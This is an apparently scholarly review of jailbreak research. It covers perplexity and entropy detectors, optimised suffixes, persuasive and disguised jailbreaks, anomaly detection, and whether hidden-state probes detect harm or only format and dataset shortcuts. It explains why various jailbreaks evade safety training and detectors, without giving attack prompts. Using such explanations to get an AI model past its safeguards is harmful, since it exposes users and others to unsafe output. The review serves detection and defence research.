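Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "Boil the egg gently" the probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last word is instead "parliament", with a probability of 1/1,024, the product falls to 1/65,536 and the perplexity rises to 16.

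An unusual phrase raises a prompt's perplexity less when the prompt is longer. If 96 tokens with a perplexity of 4 follow "Boil the egg parliament", the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 4.2. Some detectors therefore use windowed perplexity, calculating perplexity separately for short stretches of the prompt and taking the highest value.

Rare tokens, odd word order and non-standard token splits tend to raise perplexity, but an unusual situation described in fluent prose may hardly affect it. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), harmless text such as code, web addresses and mathematics also naturally has high perplexity and could cause many false alarms.

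### Gibberish with a harmless purpose

The search algorithm that produces jailbreak suffixes can also produce harmless gibberish. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, started from natural prompts, mostly ordinary instructions and encyclopedia text, and sampled the model's continuations. They then used GCG to find a string of tokens that made the same continuations likely. To measure how closely the two prompts matched, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over continuations of

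log p(continuation | natural prompt) − log p(continuation | optimised prompt)

which is zero if the two prompts have exactly the same effect. They did this in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and in a small model that they trained on children's stories.

The optimised prompts read as gibberish. For the two models whose training text the researchers could search, most tokens in these prompts were also rarer than those in the natural prompts. The optimised prompts therefore combine rare tokens with an improbable order.

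At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on a few coordinates of the last token's hidden state. The probes distinguished optimised from natural prompts with high accuracy, but accuracy was close to chance when the researchers compared natural prompts with randomly generated ones. This is surprising because random strings should be at least as strange as optimised ones. If the result holds, the probes detect some trace of the optimisation rather than gibberish in general.

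Melamed and colleagues suggest using such a classifier to catch optimised jailbreaks early, but it would presumably also flag their harmless prompts, since those are what it learned to recognise.

They also set the most distinctive coordinates to zero and checked how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. In most layers, this affected natural and optimised prompts about equally, so the optimised prompts show little sign of depending on a special part of the space.

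The researchers converted the last token's hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions for a natural prompt and its optimised counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. The final convergence was almost inevitable because the search selected prompts with the same effect on the output, though nothing in the search required the divergence in the middle layers. A prompt can therefore be far from natural text in the middle layers and still have an ordinary, harmless effect.

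### Shuffled text and intrinsic dimension

Shuffling a text changes the order of its tokens but not the tokens themselves, so it isolates the second kind of unusualness. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured how shuffling affects the intrinsic dimension of a prompt's hidden states, which is the number of dimensions along which they vary locally. For example, points along a bent wire have three coordinates each but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

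The researchers took texts of 1,024 tokens and treated the hidden states of all the tokens in one text, at one layer, as a cloud of points. They estimated the cloud's dimension from the distances between neighbours. As in Robinson and colleagues' test, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows as r^d in d dimensions, so a point's fourth-nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as its second-nearest. This ratio is 2 in one dimension and 1.07 in ten. The estimate is the value of d that best fits the ratios measured across all the tokens.

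In four models without chat training, the dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, typically at around ten. Shuffling raised the peak, and shuffling smaller blocks raised it more. Texts with a higher average surprisal (the logarithm of perplexity) also had a higher dimension.

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the link through the model's output. If the vectors of next-token probabilities are spread evenly over a D-dimensional set, their average entropy is about log D − 0.42, so doubling the dimension adds about 0.69. This calculation covers a simplified case, and the evidence for the link in early layers is mainly the observed correlation.

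The effect of shuffling reverses if each text contributes only one point. Earlier studies took the hidden state at the last token of many texts and found that shuffling lowered the dimension of the resulting cloud. A cloud of all the tokens in one text reflects how those tokens relate to each other, while a cloud of last tokens reflects how the texts differ. Most jailbreak studies use one point per prompt, so shuffled prompts may form a lower-dimensional cloud even if shuffling spreads out the tokens within each prompt.

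The researchers also used intrinsic dimension to detect malicious prompts. They gave a linear classifier the dimension at every layer of Llama 3 8B, and it was 90% to 94% accurate on three datasets of prompts with 500 to 1,000 tokens. Llama Guard 3 was 53% to 80% accurate on the same data. But the harmless examples in one dataset were extracts from general web text, books and articles, so the classifier may have learned to tell attacks from documents instead of from harmless requests. On another dataset, the classifier was only 68% accurate for prompts of 400 to 500 tokens.

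Shuffling a prompt changes the quantity that the classifier uses, but the researchers did not test the classifier on shuffled harmless prompts. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show whether malicious prompts have a distinctive shape or share one with other unusual text.

### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

A tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models questions from 20 benchmarks with the words split at random or into single characters. The table shows what share of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

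| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

On some tasks, a non-standard split into tokens improved accuracy. Grouping the digits of long numbers from the right instead of the left raised Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Llama correctly repeated unusually split words 92% of the time. But when shown a misspelt word and a correctly spelt word that had been split unusually, it identified the misspelt one only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that the model recovers the word but treats the split much like a typing error.

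The version of Llama without chat training recognised the words almost as well but responded to such prompts with garbled text. Zheng and colleagues traced the improvement to instruction tuning, in which a model learns to answer a user's text instead of continuing it. The chat template was also essential, since without one, a small model they had tuned in the same way still produced garbled text.

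These experiments measured answers, not hidden states, so they don't show where such prompts lie. They do show that a model can handle token sequences it never saw in training. That doesn't mean it will also refuse harmful requests in that form, and Zheng and colleagues note that other researchers have used non-standard splits to obtain unsafe answers.

### The outside-safety-training hypothesis

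Models learn to read and write from a very wide range of text, but they learn to refuse from a much smaller and less varied set of examples. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a model may therefore understand a harmful request in an obscure format without having learned to refuse requests in that format. They called this mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, answered some encoded requests that they refused in plain English.

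They proposed a second mechanism, competing objectives. A chat model learns to follow instructions, write plausible text and be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict even if its text is entirely ordinary.

Under the first hypothesis, a prompt's distance from the safety-training data matters, whereas perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the text in general. A well-written business letter has low perplexity even if the safety data contained no business letters, while a misspelt request that resembles many safety examples may have high perplexity. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) reports that safety-trained models are vulnerable even to natural prompts that nobody optimised as attacks. This fits the hypothesis but counts against the idea that the text must be strange.

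The hypothesis can easily become circular. If a successful jailbreak is the only evidence that a prompt lies outside the safety data, the hypothesis fits every jailbreak, so it can't predict which prompts will succeed. Testing it requires a measure of distance from the safety data that doesn't depend on how the model answered.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes one for guard models such as Llama Guard. It averages the hidden states of the guard's safe training examples to get one centre and those of the unsafe ones to get another. For a new prompt with representation f, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to each centre μ:

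d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the training examples vary in each direction. Dividing by it gives more weight to departures in directions where the examples vary little. If they typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in another, a point 10 units from the centre has a distance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. The method flags a prompt that is too far from both centres.

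The same calculation could test the hypothesis on a chat model. If the hypothesis is correct, successful jailbreaks should lie farther from the safety-training examples than failed attempts of the same type. The test requires access to those examples, which the developers of some models, such as OLMo 2, publish.

### Optimised suffixes

Optimised suffixes are the most favourable case for the hypothesis, since the early ones were both gibberish and jailbreaks. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that researchers proposed perplexity filters against them in 2023 but soon found that perplexity alone caused many false alarms.

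Newer search methods also favour fluent text. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five methods, including GCG, and matched them with 1,012 harmless prompts that had a similar spread of perplexity. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity had an AUC of 0.46 for telling the two sets apart, slightly worse than guessing. The matching was meant to produce such a result, so it is weak evidence of how well a perplexity filter would work on everyday traffic, but it shows that harmless prompts can have the same perplexity as jailbreaks.

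The suffixes were still unusual in another way. At each token, the researchers measured the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many next tokens seem plausible. They used the system prompt to determine the normal level and spread, and converted each later value into a score Z that is about 0 for normal text. They then kept a running total that cannot fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

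The detector keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero, so scores of 0.5, −1, 2, 2 and 2 give totals of 0.5, 0, 2, 4 and 6. A brief rise in the scores soon disappears from the total, but a sustained one accumulates until the total crosses a threshold. This detector had an AUC of 0.88 on the same prompts, and about 80% of its alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with between 17% and 46% for windowed perplexity.

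Optimised suffixes therefore tend to leave a model uncertain for a long stretch, even if they read fluently. But the harmless prompts had no suffixes, so the detector may be responding to any optimised text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues could test this by adding suffixes optimised for a harmless purpose, like Melamed and colleagues' prompts.

Being unusual is also not enough to make a suffix work. In Lin and colleagues' data, failed GCG prompts contained optimised suffixes too, but in Llama 2 they moved much less towards the harmless anchors than successful ones did. Something more specific than unusualness must explain this difference, and there is little evidence about what it is. Arditi and colleagues studied how a suffix suppresses refusal, but they used only one model, with 1.8 billion parameters, and one suffix, which they picked from 100 because it worked on many requests.

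### Persuasion

Persuasive jailbreaks are much harder to explain as strange text. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that their perplexity was about 24, which it describes as fluent and readable. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 tests with fluent prompts at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the tests were successful jailbreaks.

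A jailbreak therefore doesn't need improbable text. Persuasive prompts could still lie outside the safety data in the fourth sense, if those data contained few harmful requests with elaborate justifications. But competing objectives explain their success equally well, because a good reason for a request engages the model's training to be helpful. Persuasion can also lower the harmfulness score at the end of the instruction, which suggests that in some cases the model represents the request itself as less harmful. Perplexity and success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

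*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) studies combined attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists separately may succeed together because the combination is farther from its safety training. But a combined attack may also succeed because it puts more pressure on competing objectives, so its success alone would not show that distance from the training was the cause.

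### A two-by-two comparison

Whether jailbreaks share a region with unusual text depends on four groups of prompts in the same model. Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers, the first tracking harm and the second strangeness, and that three of the groups have these average positions:

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Unusual text | (0, 3) | ? |

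The missing group consists of jailbreaks that use unusual text. There are three informative places where it could be:

1. At (4, 3), the unusual text has moved harmful and harmless requests by the same amount. The model still represents the harm, and the jailbreak must work in some other way, perhaps by blocking refusal.
2. At (0, 3), the jailbreaks coincide with harmless unusual text. They share a region with it, and the model no longer represents the harm along the first direction.
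3. At (1, 8), the jailbreaks lie in a place of their own, and strangeness alone can't explain their position.

The three outcomes differ in their statistical interaction, which is the shift that unusual text causes in harmful requests minus the shift it causes in harmless ones. The interactions are (0, 0), (−4, 0) and (−3, 5), respectively.

A study that compares only jailbreaks with ordinary harmless prompts cannot separate the effect of harm from the effect of strangeness. In the first outcome, those two groups are 5 units apart, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that distance comes from each.

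It would also help to compare successful jailbreaks with harmful requests that are worded just as unusually but that the model refuses. This would show what distinguishes a request that succeeds as a jailbreak from one that is merely strange. Persuasive jailbreaks need a separate comparison with harmless requests that use the same kind of appeal, because persuasion is not unusual in the same sense as gibberish.

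### Distance from normal hidden states

Anomaly detectors learn what harmless prompts look like and flag prompts that deviate. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this approach in *Trust The Typical*. They argue that jailbreaks are atypical by definition, because they must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. Their detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. It uses three separate models that represent a text's meaning, rather than the chat model's hidden states.

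In a space with many dimensions, typical points can lie far from the centre, all at nearly the same distance. If 1,024 coordinates each vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,024 terms that average 1. The distance is therefore close to √1,024, or 32, and varies by only about 0.7. The researchers found this pattern in 10,000 safe prompts, which lay in a thin shell with almost none near the centre. A prompt at a distance of 36 is therefore very unusual, even though it is only an eighth farther out than a typical one.

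The detector worked almost perfectly in specialised areas, with an AUC of 0.996 on harmful prompts about code. But the safe prompts in each test came from the same general collection as the training data, so a detector could do well on the code test by recognising that a prompt is about code. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer false alarms than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. This is better evidence that their detector does not flag everything unfamiliar.

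The claim that jailbreaks are atypical by definition is doubtful for jailbreaks that use persuasion, at least if "typical" means probable as text. These prompts may still be atypical in meaning, but that has to be measured.

Results from hidden states are similar to those from separate embeddings and have similar problems. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) reports an average distance of 0.333 between normal prompts and jailbreaks in the last layer, twice the 0.167 between normal prompts. The comparison did not include unusual but harmless prompts, so it is unclear what the extra distance means. The choice of normal prompts also matters. When Dang and colleagues used school mathematics problems instead of general instructions as the harmless set, the layout of their t-SNE plot changed. However, no choice of harmless prompts brought all the jailbreak families into one separate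 region.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows the danger most directly. In the image-and-text model LLaVA, the Mahalanobis distance from 414 harmless examples detected jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.994. The harmless test examples came from the same dataset as those 414. The researchers then tested another anomaly detector, JailDAM, which uses embeddings from a separate model, on harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources, such as questions about medical images.

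| JailDAM's harmless test inputs | AUC | Alarms that were correct | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.91 | 95% | 98% |
| Some from unfamiliar sources | 0.71 | 57% | 95% |

The detector still caught nearly all the attacks, but 43% of its alarms were now false. It had been responding largely to unfamiliarity.

To fix this, the researchers subtract the distance to the nearest group of known attacks from the distance to the nearest group of harmless examples. A harmless but unfamiliar prompt is far from both, so it no longer automatically gets a high score. In LLaVA, this gave an AUC of 0.986 on a more varied test that included a type of attack absent from training, though the detector still flagged 15% of harmless inputs at the chosen threshold. It also failed on attacks spread over several turns of conversation until the researchers added five to ten examples of them. The method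 helps to distinguish harmful prompts from merely unusual ones, but it relies on known attacks, a dependence that anomaly detection was supposed to avoid.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) takes a different approach by tracking a prompt's representation through the model's layers. Jailbreaks made with AutoDAN were closer to malicious prompts in the early layers and moved towards harmless ones in the later layers. The detector flags prompts whose path through the layers is unusual for a harmless prompt. Melamed and colleagues' harmless gibberish also took an unusual path, diverging from natural prompts in the middle layers and returning at the end. Testing the detector on this gibberish would help show whether it picks out jailbreaks specifically or optimised text in general.

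### Which groups existing studies compare

Some studies come closer to the two-by-two comparison by changing a prompt's goal and framing separately. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rewrite harmful and harmless prompts, either keeping the goal and changing the framing or keeping the framing and changing the goal. Including versions with the framing removed, this gave 6,269 prompts. They trained a small network to split a model's hidden state into one part for the goal and another for the framing.

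The split was only partial. In Llama 3 8B, the goal explained 37% of the variance in the part meant for goals and 18% in the part meant for framings. The framing explained 22% of the variance in its own part and 18% in the other. A detector for unusual framings was 74% to 94% accurate across eight models, using the better of two versions for each. Since it relies only on the framing, it could also flag a harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak. All the prompts were fluent, so the results don't cover gibberish, and Farzam and colleagues report associations and detection accuracy, not the relative positions of the four groups.

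*False Sense of Security* (2025) compared malicious prompts with harmless versions that kept the same structure. In PCA plots of three models, the two kinds clustered together, while prompts from other datasets formed separate clusters. This suggests that structure affects a prompt's position more than harmfulness does, at least along the directions of greatest variance.

The table shows which groups the most relevant studies include. The entry for *TrajGuard* (2026) refers to its measurements, in four models, of the distance between prompts' hidden states and a harmless reference set.

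| Study | Ordinary, harmless | Unusual, harmless | Ordinary, harmful | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamed and colleagues | Yes | Optimised gibberish | No | No |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Yes | Shuffled text, in a separate experiment | Not separately | Yes |
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues | Yes | Natural text with high perplexity | No | Suffixes |
| *TrajGuard* | Yes | No | Yes | Several types |
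| Farzam and colleagues | Yes | Fluent reframings only | Yes | Fluent reframings |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Yes | Two disguises | Yes | The same two disguises |

Only Zhang and Liu's team filled all four cells with text that is unusual in form. In the invented example, their jailbreaks would lie between (4, 3) and (0, 3), because the disguises weakened the signal of harm without erasing it. But neither disguise used an optimised suffix or persuasion.

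No published study appears to have compared a single model's hidden states across ordinary prompts, harmless gibberish, harmless persuasion, plain harmful requests, suffix jailbreaks and persuasion jailbreaks. The missing harmless groups would not be hard to produce, since GCG can already generate gibberish with a harmless purpose and a language model can add the kinds of persuasive appeal used in jailbreaks to harmless requests.

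## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

Without matched groups of prompts, researchers often rely on a probe. If a linear probe sorts harmful and harmless prompts almost without error, it is tempting to conclude that the model represents harmfulness. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The probe works on prompts outside its training set, so it has not merely fitted noise.
2. It responds to harmfulness and not to some other difference between the two sets, such as topic, wording or format.
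3. It works on harmful requests in general, not only on those from the collections used to train it.
4. The information it detects affects how the model answers.

High accuracy on randomly chosen test prompts from the same datasets supports only the first claim. Supporting the last claim requires an intervention, such as Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test. Most of the dispute is about what probes respond to and whether they still work on other datasets.

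### Up to 99% accuracy before the reply

Liu, He and colleagues report in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026) that probes detected harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model generated anything. They trained a small MLP probe on the last token's hidden state at every layer, then combined several layers into a detector called Sentinel. Wrapping harmful prompts in misleading context reduced refusals by 41%, but the performance of probes in the middle layers fell by only 6%. The researchers infer that signs of harm often persist inside a model that complies, though they caution that this does not mean the model understands malicious intent.

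The training data allow a simpler explanation. The 1,000 harmful prompts were descriptions of sexually explicit images, and the 1,000 harmless ones were generated sentences about the warmth and comfort of home life. A probe can separate these sets by detecting sexual vocabulary. In the researchers' example model, the two sets were already clearly separable after the first layer, when attention has combined the words of the prompt only once. Sexual words also remain in a prompt when someone adds misleading context, which would explain why the probes kept working.

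The problem is clear on a more varied test set of 5,350 tweets, harmful requests and synthetic texts. With Qwen3 4B, Sentinel was 84.4% accurate and caught 99.96% of the harmful texts, and 84.5% of the texts it flagged were harmful. These figures imply that about 84.5% of all the texts were harmful and that Sentinel flagged practically all the harmless ones too. Flagging every text would have been just as accurate. By the same calculation, Sentinel flagged at least 90% of the harmless texts with each of the other five models tested.

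### The collapse on unfamiliar requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Cheng Wang, Zeming Wei and colleagues tested whether probes generalise. They trained support vector machines on the last layer's hidden states in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples were instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones were mostly questions, taken from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly in three of the models.

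| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
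| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Across all seven models, the probes' accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but between 0% and 43% on the two unseen harmful sets. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the low accuracy, because in Gemma 3 27B the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench requests.

The form of the requests probably contributed. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist largely of commands, such as Alpaca's "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would classify AdvBench as harmless. But this can't have been the only cue, because Dolly contains many ordinary questions and the probes classified most of them as harmless.

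The researchers also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often each word or short phrase occurs in the harmful and harmless examples. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Near-perfect accuracy on these datasets therefore usually doesn't require a language model.

The choice of layer also didn't matter much. In three models, probes on the first layer were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, but they detected 23% to 33% of AdvBench. Probes on the middle and last layers detected 32% to 46%. Versions of the models without chat training gave similar results.

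### From "make a bomb" to "make a bread"

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and Wei's team had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned requests is harmless, but the probes gave it to only 8% to 37% of them. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned requests to change their form, and the probes classified most of them correctly. These are the accuracies for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set:

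| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

A small example shows how these errors can arise. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first tracking form and the second harm. The harmful training prompts are how-to questions at (6, 2), and the harmless ones are commands at (0, 0). A support vector machine places its boundary halfway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them. It therefore computes 6 × form + 2 × harm and flags any prompt that scores above 20.

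| Invented prompt | Hidden state | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | (6, 2) | 40 | Flagged, correctly |
| How to make a bread | (6, 0) | 36 | Flagged, wrongly |
| Give me a bread recipe | (0, 0) | 0 | Passed, correctly |
| The bomb request as a command | (0, 2) | 4 | Passed, wrongly |

The error on the second prompt shows that form alone can move a prompt across the boundary. The probe still responds to content, since replacing the bomb with bread lowered the score from 40 to 36. The real probes also responded somewhat to content, as between a fifth and a quarter of the cleaned AdvBench requests in the table changed to harmless.

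The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. The researchers asked GPT-4o for replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and in one of their examples "launder money" becomes "lauder clothes". Paraphrasing may have helped partly by turning this odd English into normal English. It might also shift any prompt towards the harmless side. One could test this by paraphrasing the original harmful requests and checking whether the probe still classifies them as harmful.

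Alarming words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program).

### What a failed probe leaves open

In the invented example, the second number separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. The probe gives it little weight because the training prompts differ more in form than in harm. If a researcher trains a new probe on all four prompts, the harmful ones average (3, 2) and the harmless ones (3, 0), so the difference in means is (0, 2). A probe in this direction ignores form and classifies every prompt correctly, although the hidden states are the same as before.

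A probe learns whatever most easily separates its training sets, so its failure on new data is evidence that it learned the wrong cue, not that the model lacks a representation of harm. Wang and Wei's team reach a similar conclusion. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful requests and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones.

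These answers show that the models can recognise harm when asked. But the question makes the model process the request further, so the answers don't show that the information was already present at the end of the original prompt.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured how much a probe improves when a short request to classify the input follows the user's text. They read the hidden state at the end of the request and tested the probe on datasets it was not trained on. Adding the request raised the average AUC by 3.8 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 in Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.6 in Qwen3.5 9B, where the AUC was already high. On HarmBench, it raised Llama's AUC from 81% to 91%.

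In Llama and Gemma, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the benefit comes mostly from asking for a classification rather than from mentioning harm. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Even without the instruction, though, a probe trained on varied data reached an AUC of 81% on HarmBench, so it can find a useful signal at the end of the prompt.

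### Why some probes transfer to AdvBench and HarmBench

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) got much better results on AdvBench than Wang and Wei's team did with the same model and layer. The main difference was the training data.

| Training data for the probe on Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench requests caught | HarmBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15% | 8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 42% | 29% |
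| All of Fomin's other datasets | 91% | 43% |

Fomin's collection included jailbreaks, prompt injections, emails, and harmless questions and instructions, so a probe could not have predicted the label just by telling questions from commands. When Fomin tested on AdvBench, HarmBench was still in the training data. With both sets left out, the share of their requests that the probe caught fell from 71% to 45%, not far above the results with BeaverTailsEval. The hidden states for the two sets lie close together, so training a probe on one set means training it on requests much like those in the other.

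A probe can score highly on a well-known benchmark because its training data included a closely related dataset. To interpret such a result, a reader needs to know which datasets the probe was trained on, including the harmless ones.

### How the harmless prompts change the result

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the harmless prompts. The researchers converted an intermediate layer's hidden state at each token into next-token probabilities and calculated their entropy, without training a classifier. Their score is the fraction of token-to-token steps at which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down in Llama and Qwen and up in Gemma.

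They used the same three harmful sets throughout (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) and changed only the harmless ones. The table shows the average AUC.

| Model | Harmless prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts from JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 | 0.44 |

JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are written to resemble harmful requests. An AUC of 0.35 is worse than guessing, so in Llama and Qwen the harmful prompts tended to score higher than one group of harmless prompts and lower than the other. A score that measured harmfulness would tend to rank them above both groups.

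Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that their score reflects the structure of a prompt and can be interpreted only relative to the chosen harmless set. They leave a comparison with simple properties, such as length and vocabulary, to future work. If they had tested only the first two harmless sets, the average AUC of 0.94 would have looked like strong evidence that the score detects harm.

### A format control and its limits

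The same question arises for the probe with perfect accuracy in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. The researchers gave Qwen3 14B 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive problems. Each kind came from a different benchmark, and the benchmarks differed in format. For example, the abductive problems had two answer options, while the others had four.

To remove the effect of format, the researchers used a linear regression to predict each hidden state from its source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

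This control shows that the original accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning modes, but it removes too much to show that the modes are absent. Each kind of reasoning had its own benchmark, so the source and the label were the same variable. Suppose the three groups average 2, 5 and 11 along some direction. Subtracting what the source predicts brings all three averages to about zero, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to use. The accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. The same would happen in a study that took all its harmful prompts from AdvBench and all its harmless ones from Alpaca.

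The paper's other tests give better evidence against separate modes. When the researchers pushed hidden states from one group towards another, about five of 20 random directions did at least as well, so the effect could be due to chance. The model's written reasoning also matched the intended category only 42.5% of the time. A fairer format control would draw each kind of reasoning from several benchmarks, so that removing the effect of the source would not also remove the label.

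### Leaving out whole datasets

Standard cross-validation hides this kind of problem. It splits all the prompts at random into, for example, five parts, trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this with each of the other parts as the test set. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. If all the emails in the collection are harmless, a probe can label them correctly just by recognising that they are emails.

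Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes an entire dataset from training and tests the probe on it, then repeats the process for every other dataset. Fomin applied this to about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which were merged for the test, and compared the AUC with the result of standard cross-validation:

| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
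| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Part of the gap may come from how the AUC is calculated. Each left-out dataset has its own probe, and the AUC pools the scores of all these probes, which may not be on the same scale. However, accuracy on individual datasets also fell. For one set of password-extraction attempts, accuracy was 99.5% when the training data included other prompts from the same source and 79.4% when it did not. For another dataset, the drop was only about one point.

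Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its hidden state alone with 89% accuracy. Eleven of the 17 datasets left after the merger were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing which of these a prompt came from is enough to label it. A probe could therefore have used the dataset as a shortcut, but this doesn't show that the shortcut caused the gap. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by another 1.75 points on average. Detection improved by 21 points on one set of injected emails and fell by 34 on a set of attacks hidden in tool responses. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts explain the gap.

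Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still be too easy. Leaving out one dataset achieves little if a similar one remains in the training data, as with AdvBench and HarmBench. The test also can't rule out that the probe relies on a cue that all the harmful datasets share.

### Controls for a convincing probe study

The first check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos left each type of safe prompt out of training together with its unsafe counterparts, so the probe could not learn about one from the other. In four models, the probe's AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text classifier. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain information these classifiers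 could not extract from the words.

Success on one test set does not show that a probe will do as well on another. On a second set, with prompts from OR-Bench and Alpaca, the advantage ranged from only 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. A study should therefore report the false alarm rate on such prompts separately, because an average that includes easier harmless prompts can hide it.

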